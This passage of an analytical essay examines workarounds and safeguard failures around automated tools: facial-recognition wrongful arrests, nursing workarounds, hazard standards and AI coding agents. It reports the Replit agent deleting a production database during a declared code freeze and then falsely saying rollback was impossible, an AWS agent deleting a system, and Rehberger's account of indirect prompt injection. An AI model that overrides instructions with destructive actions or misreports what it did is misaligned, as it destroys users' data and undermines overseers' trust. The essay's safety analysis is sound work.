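Police had no other evidence against Gatlin when they filed their complaint. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges. Shute testified that he did not consider this a reliable way to identify someone. The county police say they train officers to find independent evidence and that supervisors must review such cases.

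The Post then looked for the same practice elsewhere. Of the 23 departments it found with detailed enough records, 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. Some departments denied arresting people on a match alone but gave no documents to support this. Because the 15 is a count of departments, it doesn't show how often each one made such arrests.

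In Detroit, the written rule itself is in dispute. Police there arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, partly because a state examiner had wrongly picked him from hundreds of possible matches. A letter from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maryland quotes a 2019 Detroit policy under which a match was a lead, not a positive identification. But in a statement carried by WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*, the department says that only "general policies" guided officers at the time of the arrest, and that it wrote a specific policy afterwards. If the department is right, the arrest reflected a lack of specific rules as much as a departure from existing ones.

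Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 without admitting liability. Under the new rule in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Officers requesting a warrant must attach a report on the lead that includes any flaws in the probe image. They may no longer seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup.

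The ban on relying on a lineup matters because a lineup is often not the independent evidence it appears to be. The software picks out people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who chooses the same person may be repeating the software's mistake. Yu and Wessler, in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* (2026), an ACLU article, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups.

Similar arrests have continued in places where senior officials reject the practice. T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, Florida, told a television station in 2025 that he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes how Waters's own agency pursued Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away and whose time cards showed he was at work.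 Besides the match, the only identification step on record was a photo lineup. The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume the match had decided the matter.

In Florence, Kentucky, the Post had found four arrests made without independent evidence, and the local prosecutor defended letting officers "use common sense". In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a Florence detective, Ryan Kilmer, over his arrest for cheque fraud. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the department's policy did not let officers establish probable cause from a match without further investigation. Kilmer's sworn complaint attributed the match to "investigative tools". Osorio had been at work in Nebraska. The judge saw "good reason" to think a fuller account would have prevented the warrant, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest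 Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio's account has not yet been tested at trial.

The wording of such a complaint can disable a second safeguard, the review of the evidence that a judge is supposed to carry out before anyone goes to jail. A judge who reads only that police "identified" a suspect has no reason to ask how good the picture was.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

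Replit lets people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the company SaaStr, was using it under rules he had written. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up*, 2025). During the freeze, the agent deleted his production database, which held live data.

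The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, he reported that "the rollback did work". He also asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it ignored every order. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it should never have been possible, and offered a refund.

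The agent, not an employee, broke the rule here. The human practice at issue was relying on a typed instruction as a safeguard. A colleague has some reason to follow an instruction because they can be disciplined, but nothing in the system kept this agent away from the live data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) lists the changes Masad announced: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without risk to live code. Separate databases protect the live data even when the agent disregards its instructions, provided it cannot access the production database.

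Much of the coverage repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". The model generated this statement when Lemkin asked for an explanation, and it is no more reliable than the false message about the rollback. Most of the other public evidence comes from posts by Lemkin and Masad, who agree that the deletion happened and that the agent should not have been able to do it.

Incident databases can preserve early mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, still lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. An entry in the AI Incident Database incorrectly dates Williams's arrest to 2022 and his settlement to 2023. Anyone who uses such entries to count outcomes or track trends will repeat these errors unless they check the original statements.

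### Amazon and the missing second approval

The dispute over Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, concerns a disruption in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without the approval from a second person that would normally be required. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes the reported result as a 13-hour outage.

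Amazon rejects this explanation and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

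TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* concedes that a person could have made the same error but notes that a person didn't make this one.

Both explanations can be true. The agent could not have deleted the environment without the excess permissions, but an engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less destructive fix. Access controls designed for people rely partly on most people hesitating before they delete something large. Amazon is right that the settings were wrong, but the fact that the same accident could happen with another tool doesn't show that it would be equally likely.

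The rule the engineers departed from is also unclear. The Financial Times describes a second approval as normal, yet Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. Perhaps approval had been a custom, or a requirement that covered people's changes but not this route to the system. Amazon's internal report might settle the question, but the company has not published it. The newspaper also reported a second incident, but Amazon calls the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false".

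### What one incident can prove

A single case is enough to prove that a practice can lead to harm, however rarely it does. Gatlin's case shows that a lineup can fail to catch a bad match. According to the file, a bad picture produced a candidate, detectives steered a witness toward him, and police arrested him with no other evidence. Lemkin's case shows that a typed freeze can fail to protect live data.

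The details can also show that an incident labelled a facial-recognition error had another cause. In some cases the software had found the right face, so more accurate software would not have helped. Police in Miami jailed Jason Vernau for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after the bank's investigator sent them the wrong video clip. Vernau was the man in the clip, but he was cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a man whose photographs a stranger had taken from the internet and sent to an undercover officer. The software led police to the man in the photographs, who had nothing to do with the messages.

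### What people knew at the time

Once everyone knows that a suspect was innocent, each check that police skipped seems like an obvious one to make. Detectives skip similar checks when the suspect turns out to be guilty, and nobody asks them why. Knowing the outcome makes the departure from the rule look like the cause, even if other failures contributed as much. In Gatlin's case, detectives also broke accepted practice for lineups, and in a fair lineup the guard might have said he couldn't tell.

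Courts try to guard against hindsight by asking what an officer knew at the time. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition match and a lineup in which the victim picked her photograph. Ed White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit because the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Detroit's 2024 rule would have barred a warrant based only on that match and lineup, so a reader who applies it to the 2023 arrest will see a violation, even though the rule did not yet exist and the court found probable cause.

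What an officer knew at the time doesn't always excuse him, since it depends on what he bothered to find out. *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed by the ACLU of Florida over another Florida arrest, alleges that police already had licence-plate data suggesting that Robert Dillon's vehicles were not in the county, and left this out of the warrant application. If that is true, criticising the police for the omission does not rely on hindsight.

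### The cases nobody reports

In all eight wrongful arrests that the Post knew of, police had no independent evidence connecting the person with the crime. How strongly this suggests that arrests without such evidence are more prone to error depends on how common they are. If independent evidence made no difference to the risk of error, and half of all arrests that followed a match lacked it, the chance that all eight errors would fall in that half is 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256. If 90% of such arrests lacked it, the chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so eight out of eight would be unremarkable.

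Nobody knows the real percentage, because police seldom disclose that they used the software. The cases themselves are a better argument for the rule, because time cards or bank records would have cleared the suspect if someone had checked them.

The count of errors is incomplete too. Most of the wrongful arrests that become public involve someone who could prove he was elsewhere. A person who was home alone a mile from the crime may never clear his name. The total also depends on which cases are counted. The Post counted Vernau, but he is not on Yu and Wessler's later list of 14 people, which covers only those whom police arrested over an erroneous match. That list includes Kimberlee Williams, who was arrested in 2021, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that police are making more mistakes.

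Even complete figures can mislead if the denominator is wrong. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites a police trial in Western Australia that scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police reported the error rate as 0.0009% of faces scanned. About 4% of alerts were incorrect, which is the rate that matters to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Neither rate measures how well officers checked an alert before acting on it.

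Incident reports also leave out people who handled the same situation safely. In 2025 police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, after facial recognition software used in neighbouring West Fargo matched her to the photo on a fake ID. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance pictures of the thief. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city admits it had no formal written policy on the software but denies its officers treated the match as an identification. Lipps spent nearly six months in custody, some of it connected with unrelated probation violations.

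According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, her lawsuit alleges that a West Fargo investigator had the same lead and did not seek a warrant. If so, the public knows about his caution only because another department's mistake led to a lawsuit. Departures from a written rule that prevent harm are just as easy to miss. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, broke protocol when he refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, and the patient's chart would probably not show that he did.

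Reports that begin with an accident can't show how long staff had been departing from the rule or how often this went well, which also affects judgments about coding agents. In Anthropic's usage data, many developers let an agent run commands without approving them, and most of those sessions presumably end without a deleted database. Safety researchers call it normalized deviance when a departure comes to seem normal because no harm has followed.

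Detroit's settlement required police to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a match preceded an arrest or a warrant, and to record whether independent evidence supported it. Such an audit is one way to fill the gap, because it includes arrests that nobody complained about. The audit clause requires police to notify prosecutors of unsupported arrests, but not to publish the results.

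### Ordinary shifts at a Reno casino

Court filings in Reno, Nevada, give unusual detail about routine practice before an incident. In September 2023 a casino's software matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there, and a police officer arrested Killinger. The officer has said he had responded to up to hundreds of such calls, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

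The casino's security director testified that about 10% of alerts were false. A former guard said in a sworn declaration that it was closer to half and that staff regularly joked about them. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports both estimates, along with the guard's claim that staff were under constant pressure to make arrests. The estimates don't measure wrongful arrests, since guards may have dismissed many false alerts before calling the police. But they suggest that staff knew the software made mistakes long before anyone sued.

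A Reno detective later watched video of the banned man and concluded that he was not Killinger. According to court records, her superiors ordered her not to write a report. Her conclusion might never have become public without the lawsuit.

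## Whether workarounds show resilience or normalized deviance

Nurses at Duke read charts before phoning a doctor, and guards at a Reno casino reportedly joked about false matches. Both groups had adapted to an unreliable tool, and their adaptations had become routine.

Safety researchers interpret workarounds as either adaptive resilience or normalized deviance. Adaptive resilience is the capacity to keep work safe by adjusting to conditions that the rule-makers did not foresee. In normalized deviance, people mistake a lack of harm so far for safety.

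### People as the source of safety

Hollnagel and colleagues contrast two ideas of safety, which they call Safety-I and Safety-II. Under Safety-I, an organisation is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and people are mainly a hazard because they perform less consistently than equipment. Under Safety-II, it is safe when as many things as possible go right, and people are a resource because they can adjust to changing conditions.

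They object to the assumption, which they attribute to Safety-I, that work has two distinct modes, one in which everyone follows the plan and things go right, and another in which something malfunctions and things go wrong. In their view, good and bad outcomes come from the same everyday adjustments. Hollnagel (2017) explains in slides for a talk that every adjustment is approximate because time, staff and information are limited. For example, a nurse who recognises patients by their faces instead of reading their wristbands makes the same adjustment when she is right as when she confuses two similar-looking men who have swapped beds.

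Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, and David Woods, who studied how people work with machines, described such adjustments in their 1996 paper *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room*. It followed the arrival of a computerised monitoring system for heart surgery, which created extra work that tended to fall at the busiest moments. The anaesthetists changed how they set up the system, and where that was not enough they changed their own routines to suit it. A poorly fitting system can therefore be safe largely because of its users' adjustments.

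This is a good argument against punishing every departure from procedure, but it doesn't help managers much in choosing which departures to allow. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) describes the aim of resilience engineering as reinforcing variation that leads to success and dampening variation that leads to harm. If the same adjustment can lead to either, a good result alone doesn't show a manager which kind it is.

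### How a departure becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalized deviance by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account. On earlier flights, engineers had recorded erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets. Because those shuttles returned, the erosion gradually became accepted. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in below-freezing weather. Managers, who had once required proof that a launch was safe, now expected the engineers to prove that it was unsafe.

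In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. A worker's honest confidence in a familiar shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut is safe.

A little arithmetic shows how weak a run of successes can be. Challenger was on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁴. To find the highest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time, solve

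(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.12. So 24 safe flights were compatible with a chance of disaster of about one in eight. For a developer whose agent has run 1,000 commands without harm, the same calculation gives 0.3%, which would mean about 75 harmful commands in a year of 25,000.

The calculation also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. The morning of the launch was unusually cold, so even a thousand flights in mild weather would have been a poor guide. Engineers could learn more from the eroded seals than from the number of safe landings.

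Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in a 1997 paper why work tends to drift in this direction. He pictured work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money past the first, people have more work than they will accept past the second, and accidents happen past the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary and workers push it away from the second, so both push it toward the third. They feel costs and tiredness every day but seldom see the safety boundary before they cross it. If there are several layers of protection, removing one may have no visible effect. A developer who stops reading commands notices the minutes she saves, but not that she has one fewer check to protect her files from a bad command.

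René Amalberti and colleagues applied a similar model to healthcare in 2006. They described violations that supervisors tolerate and that benefit both staff and managers, for example by helping them finish the day's operations on time. Practice can settle outside the written rules and stay there for years without an accident. The danger grows when some people go beyond this already loosened norm. Amalberti and colleagues wanted organisations to manage their violations and did not expect any to eliminate them.

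In 2010 the medical ethicist John Banja listed reasons that health workers break rules. Some think a rule is foolish or inefficient, some don't know it, and some believe they are breaking it for the patient's good. Colleagues who disagree may be afraid to speak up. Saying that a workaround is for the patient's good doesn't help an observer tell normalized deviance from resilience, because workers whose adjustments actually protect patients give the same reason.

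Accounts of normalized deviance rely heavily on disasters. Barkett and colleagues, whose cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, accept that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. At Three Mile Island, operators had long handled minor faults informally because they could not treat each one as a crisis. A researcher who visited a year before the 1979 accident might have described this as resilience.

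### Barcodes and medicine charts

Hospitals provide better evidence of what workarounds do on ordinary days. In a 2008 study, Ross Koppel and colleagues examined barcode systems for giving medicines at five American hospitals. A nurse has to scan the patient's wristband and the medicine at the bedside, and the software gives a warning if they don't match. The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including smudged labels, damaged wristbands, flat batteries and weak wireless signals. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes and scanned those instead.

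A nurse who can't scan a wet wristband still has to give the medicine. Scanning a barcode on the doorframe instead creates a record that looks like a bedside check, but it doesn't identify the person in the bed. This workaround gets the medicine to the patient on time but also removes the protection against giving it to the wrong person. Koppel and colleagues described the errors that could follow but did not measure how many patients were harmed.

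In a 2003 study of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson found that missing supplies and broken equipment kept interrupting the nurses, who usually solved the problem themselves and told nobody who could have prevented it from recurring. A nurse short of clean sheets, for instance, might take some from another ward. Her patient gets a clean bed, but the other ward runs short, and the laundry staff never learn that they delivered too few.

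*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of nurses' own views. It draws on observation during 91 shifts on six wards at two Australian hospitals, and on interviews and focus groups, with 113 participants in all. The ethics approvals appear to date from around 2010, though, and the software was an ordinary electronic system for ordering and recording medicines.

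The rules required nurses to take a wheeled computer to each bedside to check the patient against the chart. When a patient had an infection, nurses often left the computer at the door because it might carry bacteria to the next room. One nurse described weighing the risk of spreading infection against the risk of a medication error. To reduce the risk of error, nurses labelled the medicine cups or had a colleague stand at the door and read the chart aloud. Debono and colleagues call these steps secondary workarounds. They are good evidence of resilience, since the nurses had seen the new danger their workaround created and added a check against it.

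Other habits are harder to defend. Nurses marked late medicines as "delayed" to clear the overdue warning. Some gave medicines early and signed for them at the scheduled time. Until they signed, colleagues could not see from the chart that the patient had already had the dose, so nurses relied on telling one another. A nurse who wasn't told might have given the dose again.

The screen's design may have encouraged this. At one hospital, overdue warnings appeared beside patients' names on a list, so colleagues could see whose patient was waiting. Nurses there talked about having failed and worried that others would think they were lazy. At the second hospital, the warning appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and nurses treated it as a reminder. But nurses there also shared responsibility for patients as a team, so the screen may not explain the whole difference.

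*Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies and found that few had measured the effects of workarounds, so there is little evidence on whether they do more good than harm. The 2025 paper cites more recent work by Tucker and colleagues suggesting that workarounds can lead to better patient outcomes when nurses use them to get past operational failures, and to worse ones when they use them to avoid a process. This distinction is useful, but one action can do both. A nurse who leaves the computer at the door of an infectious patient's room avoids spreading bacteria and also saves herself the trouble of cleaning it.

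### Adaptation that hides the need for redesign

Robert Wears co-wrote the case for Safety-II with Hollnagel, but he also recognised that successful adjustment can have drawbacks. In a 2014 editorial, *The Tragedy of Adaptability*, he and Zachary Hettinger argued that clinicians make poor software work so well that the people who could redesign it don't see the need. A bad design can therefore last longer when its users are more skilful.

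A manager checking the Australian medicine charts, for example, would have found many doses recorded as on time, although nurses had given some of them earlier and signed for them later. Staff who supported the software told Debono and colleagues that they could see what the system had recorded but had to infer what had actually happened.

Resilience engineers have a partial answer. *Learning From Lessons Learned* lists four abilities that an organisation needs: responding to disturbances, monitoring, anticipating disruption, and learning from experience. A nurse who fixes a problem and tells nobody has responded to it, but by this standard her skill is not enough to make the hospital resilient, because the hospital has learned nothing from the problem.

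Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more basic criticism in *Safety III* (2020). She argues that Hollnagel's "Safety-I" has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. If she is right, Safety-II looks attractive partly because its supporters compare it with a caricature. A later paper with the same main title, *Safety III* (2026), describes Safety-II as the opposite of a systems engineering approach. It uses radiation therapy to show what engineering can cover, since the analysis there includes diagnosis, treatment plans and the procedures for delivering radiation as well as the machine.

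Some of this disagreement may come from looking at different industries. Hollnagel and colleagues mainly describe methods that hospitals adopted around 2000, such as root cause analysis, which works backwards from an accident to a removable cause. They say other industries were already questioning these methods, so their description could be fair to hospitals but not to aerospace engineers. But they also include Leveson's own accident model among those that reason backwards from harm to its causes, so the dispute goes beyond healthcare. They recommend combining Safety-I and Safety-II, which would allow much of what Leveson wants.

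In practice, the disagreement is about who should compensate when an AI tool fits the work poorly. Sepsis Watch gave no reasons for its scores, so the nurses looked for reasons in the chart. A manager persuaded by Safety-II would make sure they had time to do this, while an engineer persuaded by Leveson would ask why the design left it to them. A hospital can do both by giving the nurses time now and asking for a better design.

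### Rehberger's warning about AI agents

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on language models' output. Because that output is unreliable, he argues, designers should put controls such as access checks between the model and anything it could damage. Instead, companies increasingly let agents act directly. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time".

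Rehberger describes two ways this can end badly. An agent may make a mistake, such as wiping a production database, or an attacker may exploit the lack of controls through indirect prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A good record is weak evidence against the second danger if nobody has yet attacked the system. The damage could also be widespread, because many products rely on similar models and an attack on one often works on others.

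Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, endorsed Rehberger's argument in a post titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). He asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious and well-publicised economic harm. Later that month, in *2025*, his review of the year, Willison (2025) admitted that he ran agents with automatic approval all the time, despite knowing the risks. He wrote, "It hasn't burned me yet," and added that this was the problem.

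By May 2026, Willison no longer read every line of code that agents wrote for his production software. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) compares this with using a service built by another team at a large company. He would read that team's documentation, try the service, and look at the code only if something went wrong. But unlike a team, an agent has no professional reputation to lose, so he still felt uneasy and saw an element of normalized deviance in his own habits. The introduction to an interview with him in Lenny's Newsletter mentions his forecast of an "AI Challenger disaster". He expects it to come from what he calls the lethal trifecta, an agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers, and send information out.

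Willison reads less code because agents have become more reliable, which also suggests an objection to Rehberger. If agents now make fewer mistakes on routine code, reading less of it may be a sensible response to evidence. Many people who use agents also never had a rule about reading commands, so they are not breaking their own rule, as NASA did when it drifted from its safety standards. Rehberger's argument fits vendors better, because they tell users to double-check the output while selling them agents that act on it.

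Barkett and colleagues face the same difficulty with AI companies, whose revised safety policies could reflect learning or normalized deviance. They suggest that revisions that reflect learning should follow new safety information, while those that reflect normalized deviance should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch. The same test works for one person. A developer who stops reading a certain kind of command after checking several hundred has learned something about it, but one who stops in the week before a deadline has probably just given in to pressure.

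### Five questions to ask about a practice

A worker's good intentions and a run of good results can't settle whether a practice is safe, so an observer needs other evidence. The theories and the hospital studies suggest five questions.

One test is whether the practice catches errors at a known rate. Finding that rate means reviewing past cases or planting errors and counting how many errors people catch, because a count of safe days doesn't show it. The official rule needs the same test. Debono and colleagues cite research indicating that having two nurses check a medicine adds little safety unless each checks independently. If so, nurses who skip a second check that isn't independent lose little protection.

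A workaround is more useful when someone who can fix the tool or the rule learns about it. Insiders may no longer notice what needs fixing. In *Normalization of deviance*, an essay about software companies, Luu describes mentioning something that everyone at work thinks is normal and watching the listener's smile turn to horror. A manager could ask new staff what surprises them, before they get used to it.

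One test of a workaround is whether it leaves a margin for bad days, since Rasmussen's concern was that nobody can see the boundary of safe operation. A workaround may succeed with normal staffing and an average number of alerts because people have a few minutes to spare, but fail when two colleagues are ill or the tool starts making twice as many mistakes.

*Can people reverse it?* The question applies to both the single action and the habit. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can take back a dose of medicine. Habits become harder to reverse once staffing depends on them. One Australian nurse said that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous medicine, patients would die waiting for their drugs. She was probably exaggerating, but her comment suggests that the ward could not have returned to the written rule without more staff.

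A workaround deserves more suspicion when one person benefits and another bears the risk. At one Australian hospital, casual nurses were not allowed to hold the ward's keys, yet managers sometimes put them in charge and ignored the breach. One nurse said that if anything happened she would be "hung out to dry". The hospital got its shift covered, but the nurse risked her job and patients were exposed to whatever harm the rule was meant to prevent.

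### One practice, several answers

The answers below cover three practices: Duke nurses reading the chart before they call, Allegheny County screeners discounting a risk score, and developers approving an agent's commands without reading them.

| | Reading the chart | Discounting the score | Approving unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known catch rate? | No, nobody counted | Partly, from a later study | Zero for unread commands, and low in a test of manual approval |
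| Does anyone learn? | Yes, it became an official step | Not enough to expose the software fault | The vendor did, from usage data |
| Margin for bad days? | Shrinks as alerts pile up | Untested | Depends on what the agent can reach |
| Reversible? | A call is, lost hours are not | Only in part | Code usually is, a leaked password is not |
| Who carries the risk? | Mostly the patient | The child and the family | The developer, her employer or its customers |

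Reading the chart before calling looks like the clearest case of resilience, but it may leave little margin when several warnings arrive together. Suppose five patients' cards turn red at once, a chart takes five minutes to read and a call takes three. A nurse who reads each chart before calling starts her fifth call after 37 minutes. If she called without reading, she would start it after 12. The reading delays care very little on a quiet night, but here the fifth patient waits an extra 25 minutes while she prepares calls that may concern false warnings. She could shorten that wait by first calling about the patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis and reading the other charts afterwards. The hospital would have to tell her that she may, because an official practice is harder to drop when it stops helping.

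Whether the screeners' habit of disregarding scores shows resilience or normalized deviance depends on the direction of the error. Screeners were better at resisting scores that the software fault had made too low than scores it had made too high. A screener who wrongly ignores a high score may leave a child in danger until somebody calls again, which may never happen. A screener who wrongly ignores a low score sends an investigator to a safe family, and the family can't undo the visit even if the case closes the next day. A county that recorded only that the screener disagreed with the score would mix these cases together.

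The habit also fails the test of learning, because the better the screeners did, the less reason the county had to suspect its database. Wears and Hettinger's warning applies here.

Anthropic's test with planted commands suggested that requiring developers to read commands before approving them was a weak control. A developer who approves commands unread may therefore lose less protection than the rule implies, although this workaround seems the easiest to condemn. This is an argument for a better control, such as limiting what the agent can reach, rather than for having none.

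Limits of this kind can give developers a margin of safety that their reading doesn't. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that its coding agent, Codex, had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access with no sandbox (a closed-off space that limits the damage it can do) and no automatic review. The model tried to redefine the user's home folder as a temporary one, then deleted the real folder by mistake. In a sandbox, the same mistake would probably have done little harm.

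Some of the Australian nurses kept the full check for the most dangerous medicines even when they skipped it for others. Developers seem worse at matching their checks to the risk. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, respondents most often approved actions without close review when those actions used the internet or connected tools. Such actions can expose an agent to a stranger's instructions and give it a way to send data out. A developer who approves these requests unread on a disposable cloud machine that holds only public code takes a small, mostly reversible risk. If she does the same on a laptop with access to customers' records, she puts those customers at risk without their knowledge.

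## Hazards found in use that design-time analyses leave out

Before a hospital starts using an AI tool, the vendor and the hospital's safety staff usually have to write down what could go wrong and what will prevent it. This design-time hazard analysis is based on the tool's specification and intended use, and it often relies on a person to catch the tool's mistakes. In the field studies, how well people caught mistakes varied with workload, staffing and habit. An analysis that treats their checking as constant will miss the hazards that arise when it changes.

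### What the documents require

The international standard ISO 14971 applies to medical devices, including software. It requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, evaluate and control the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Once the product is in use, the manufacturer must also collect information about it and look for hazards the analysis missed.

IEC 62366-1, a usability standard, requires the manufacturer to describe the users and their surroundings, work out how they might misread or mishandle the device, and test the design with them. The process covers correct use and use errors. It does not assess or reduce the risks of "abnormal use", which is a deliberate departure that no reasonable change to the interface could prevent. When the nurse on the invented ward retyped old readings to open a drug chart, that may or may not have been abnormal use, depending on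 whether a better screen would have removed her reason for doing it.

England has two further standards for health software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Manufacturers must keep a hazard log, write a safety case (a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough) and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, DCB0129 covers only risks to patients, while ISO 14971 also covers risks to users. DCB0129 therefore covers a nurse's exhaustion only if it could harm a patient.

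For now, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the English standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. NHS England says future versions are likely to use newer powers that make compliance compulsory. Its consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

The EU AI Act divides the duties in a similar way. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use them, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according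 to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, places medical devices in the second group.

Many of the tools in the field studies fall outside all these rules. A coding agent, for instance, is usually neither a medical device nor a high-risk system under the Act.

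### The reviewer as a risk control

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that "persist despite the application of other requirements". The human reviewer thus has to deal with risks that the tool's design, data and testing have failed to remove. She must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires providers to help her stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

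The provider identifies the oversight measures, but the deployer may have to carry them out. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for this. A provider can therefore specify that a nurse will review every alert, while the deployer decides how many nurses are on shift. If a nurse has only thirty seconds for each alert, knowing about automation bias will do little to help the nurse avoid it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias.

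AI developers also count on a reviewer. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, asked 19 data scientists how people and AI should share six tasks in intensive care. About 90% agreed that AI could support prescribing but that people would always be needed. One reasoned that, because errors are so serious, "a medical professional should always review and approve the suggestions". Another's reason was that AI tools don't take legal liability for decisions. A reviewer appointed for the second reason may be there mainly to take the blame, which she can do without having time to find errors.

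In a hazard log, the same idea takes up a few words. The invented ward's log had "nurse assesses patient" beside "false alarm". A fuller version of that row might look like this:

| Hazard | Initial risk | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm leads to needless treatment | Medium | Nurse assesses patient | Low |

The fall from medium to low depends entirely on the nurse, yet the row doesn't specify how many alerts she can assess in an hour or how many false alarms she is likely to recognise. The first column of ratings can also be ambiguous. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy that trains people to use the standards, reports that readers interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in NHS England's template in many different ways. A team counts the nurse's check twice if it assumes the check when rating the initial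 risk and then also lists it as a control.
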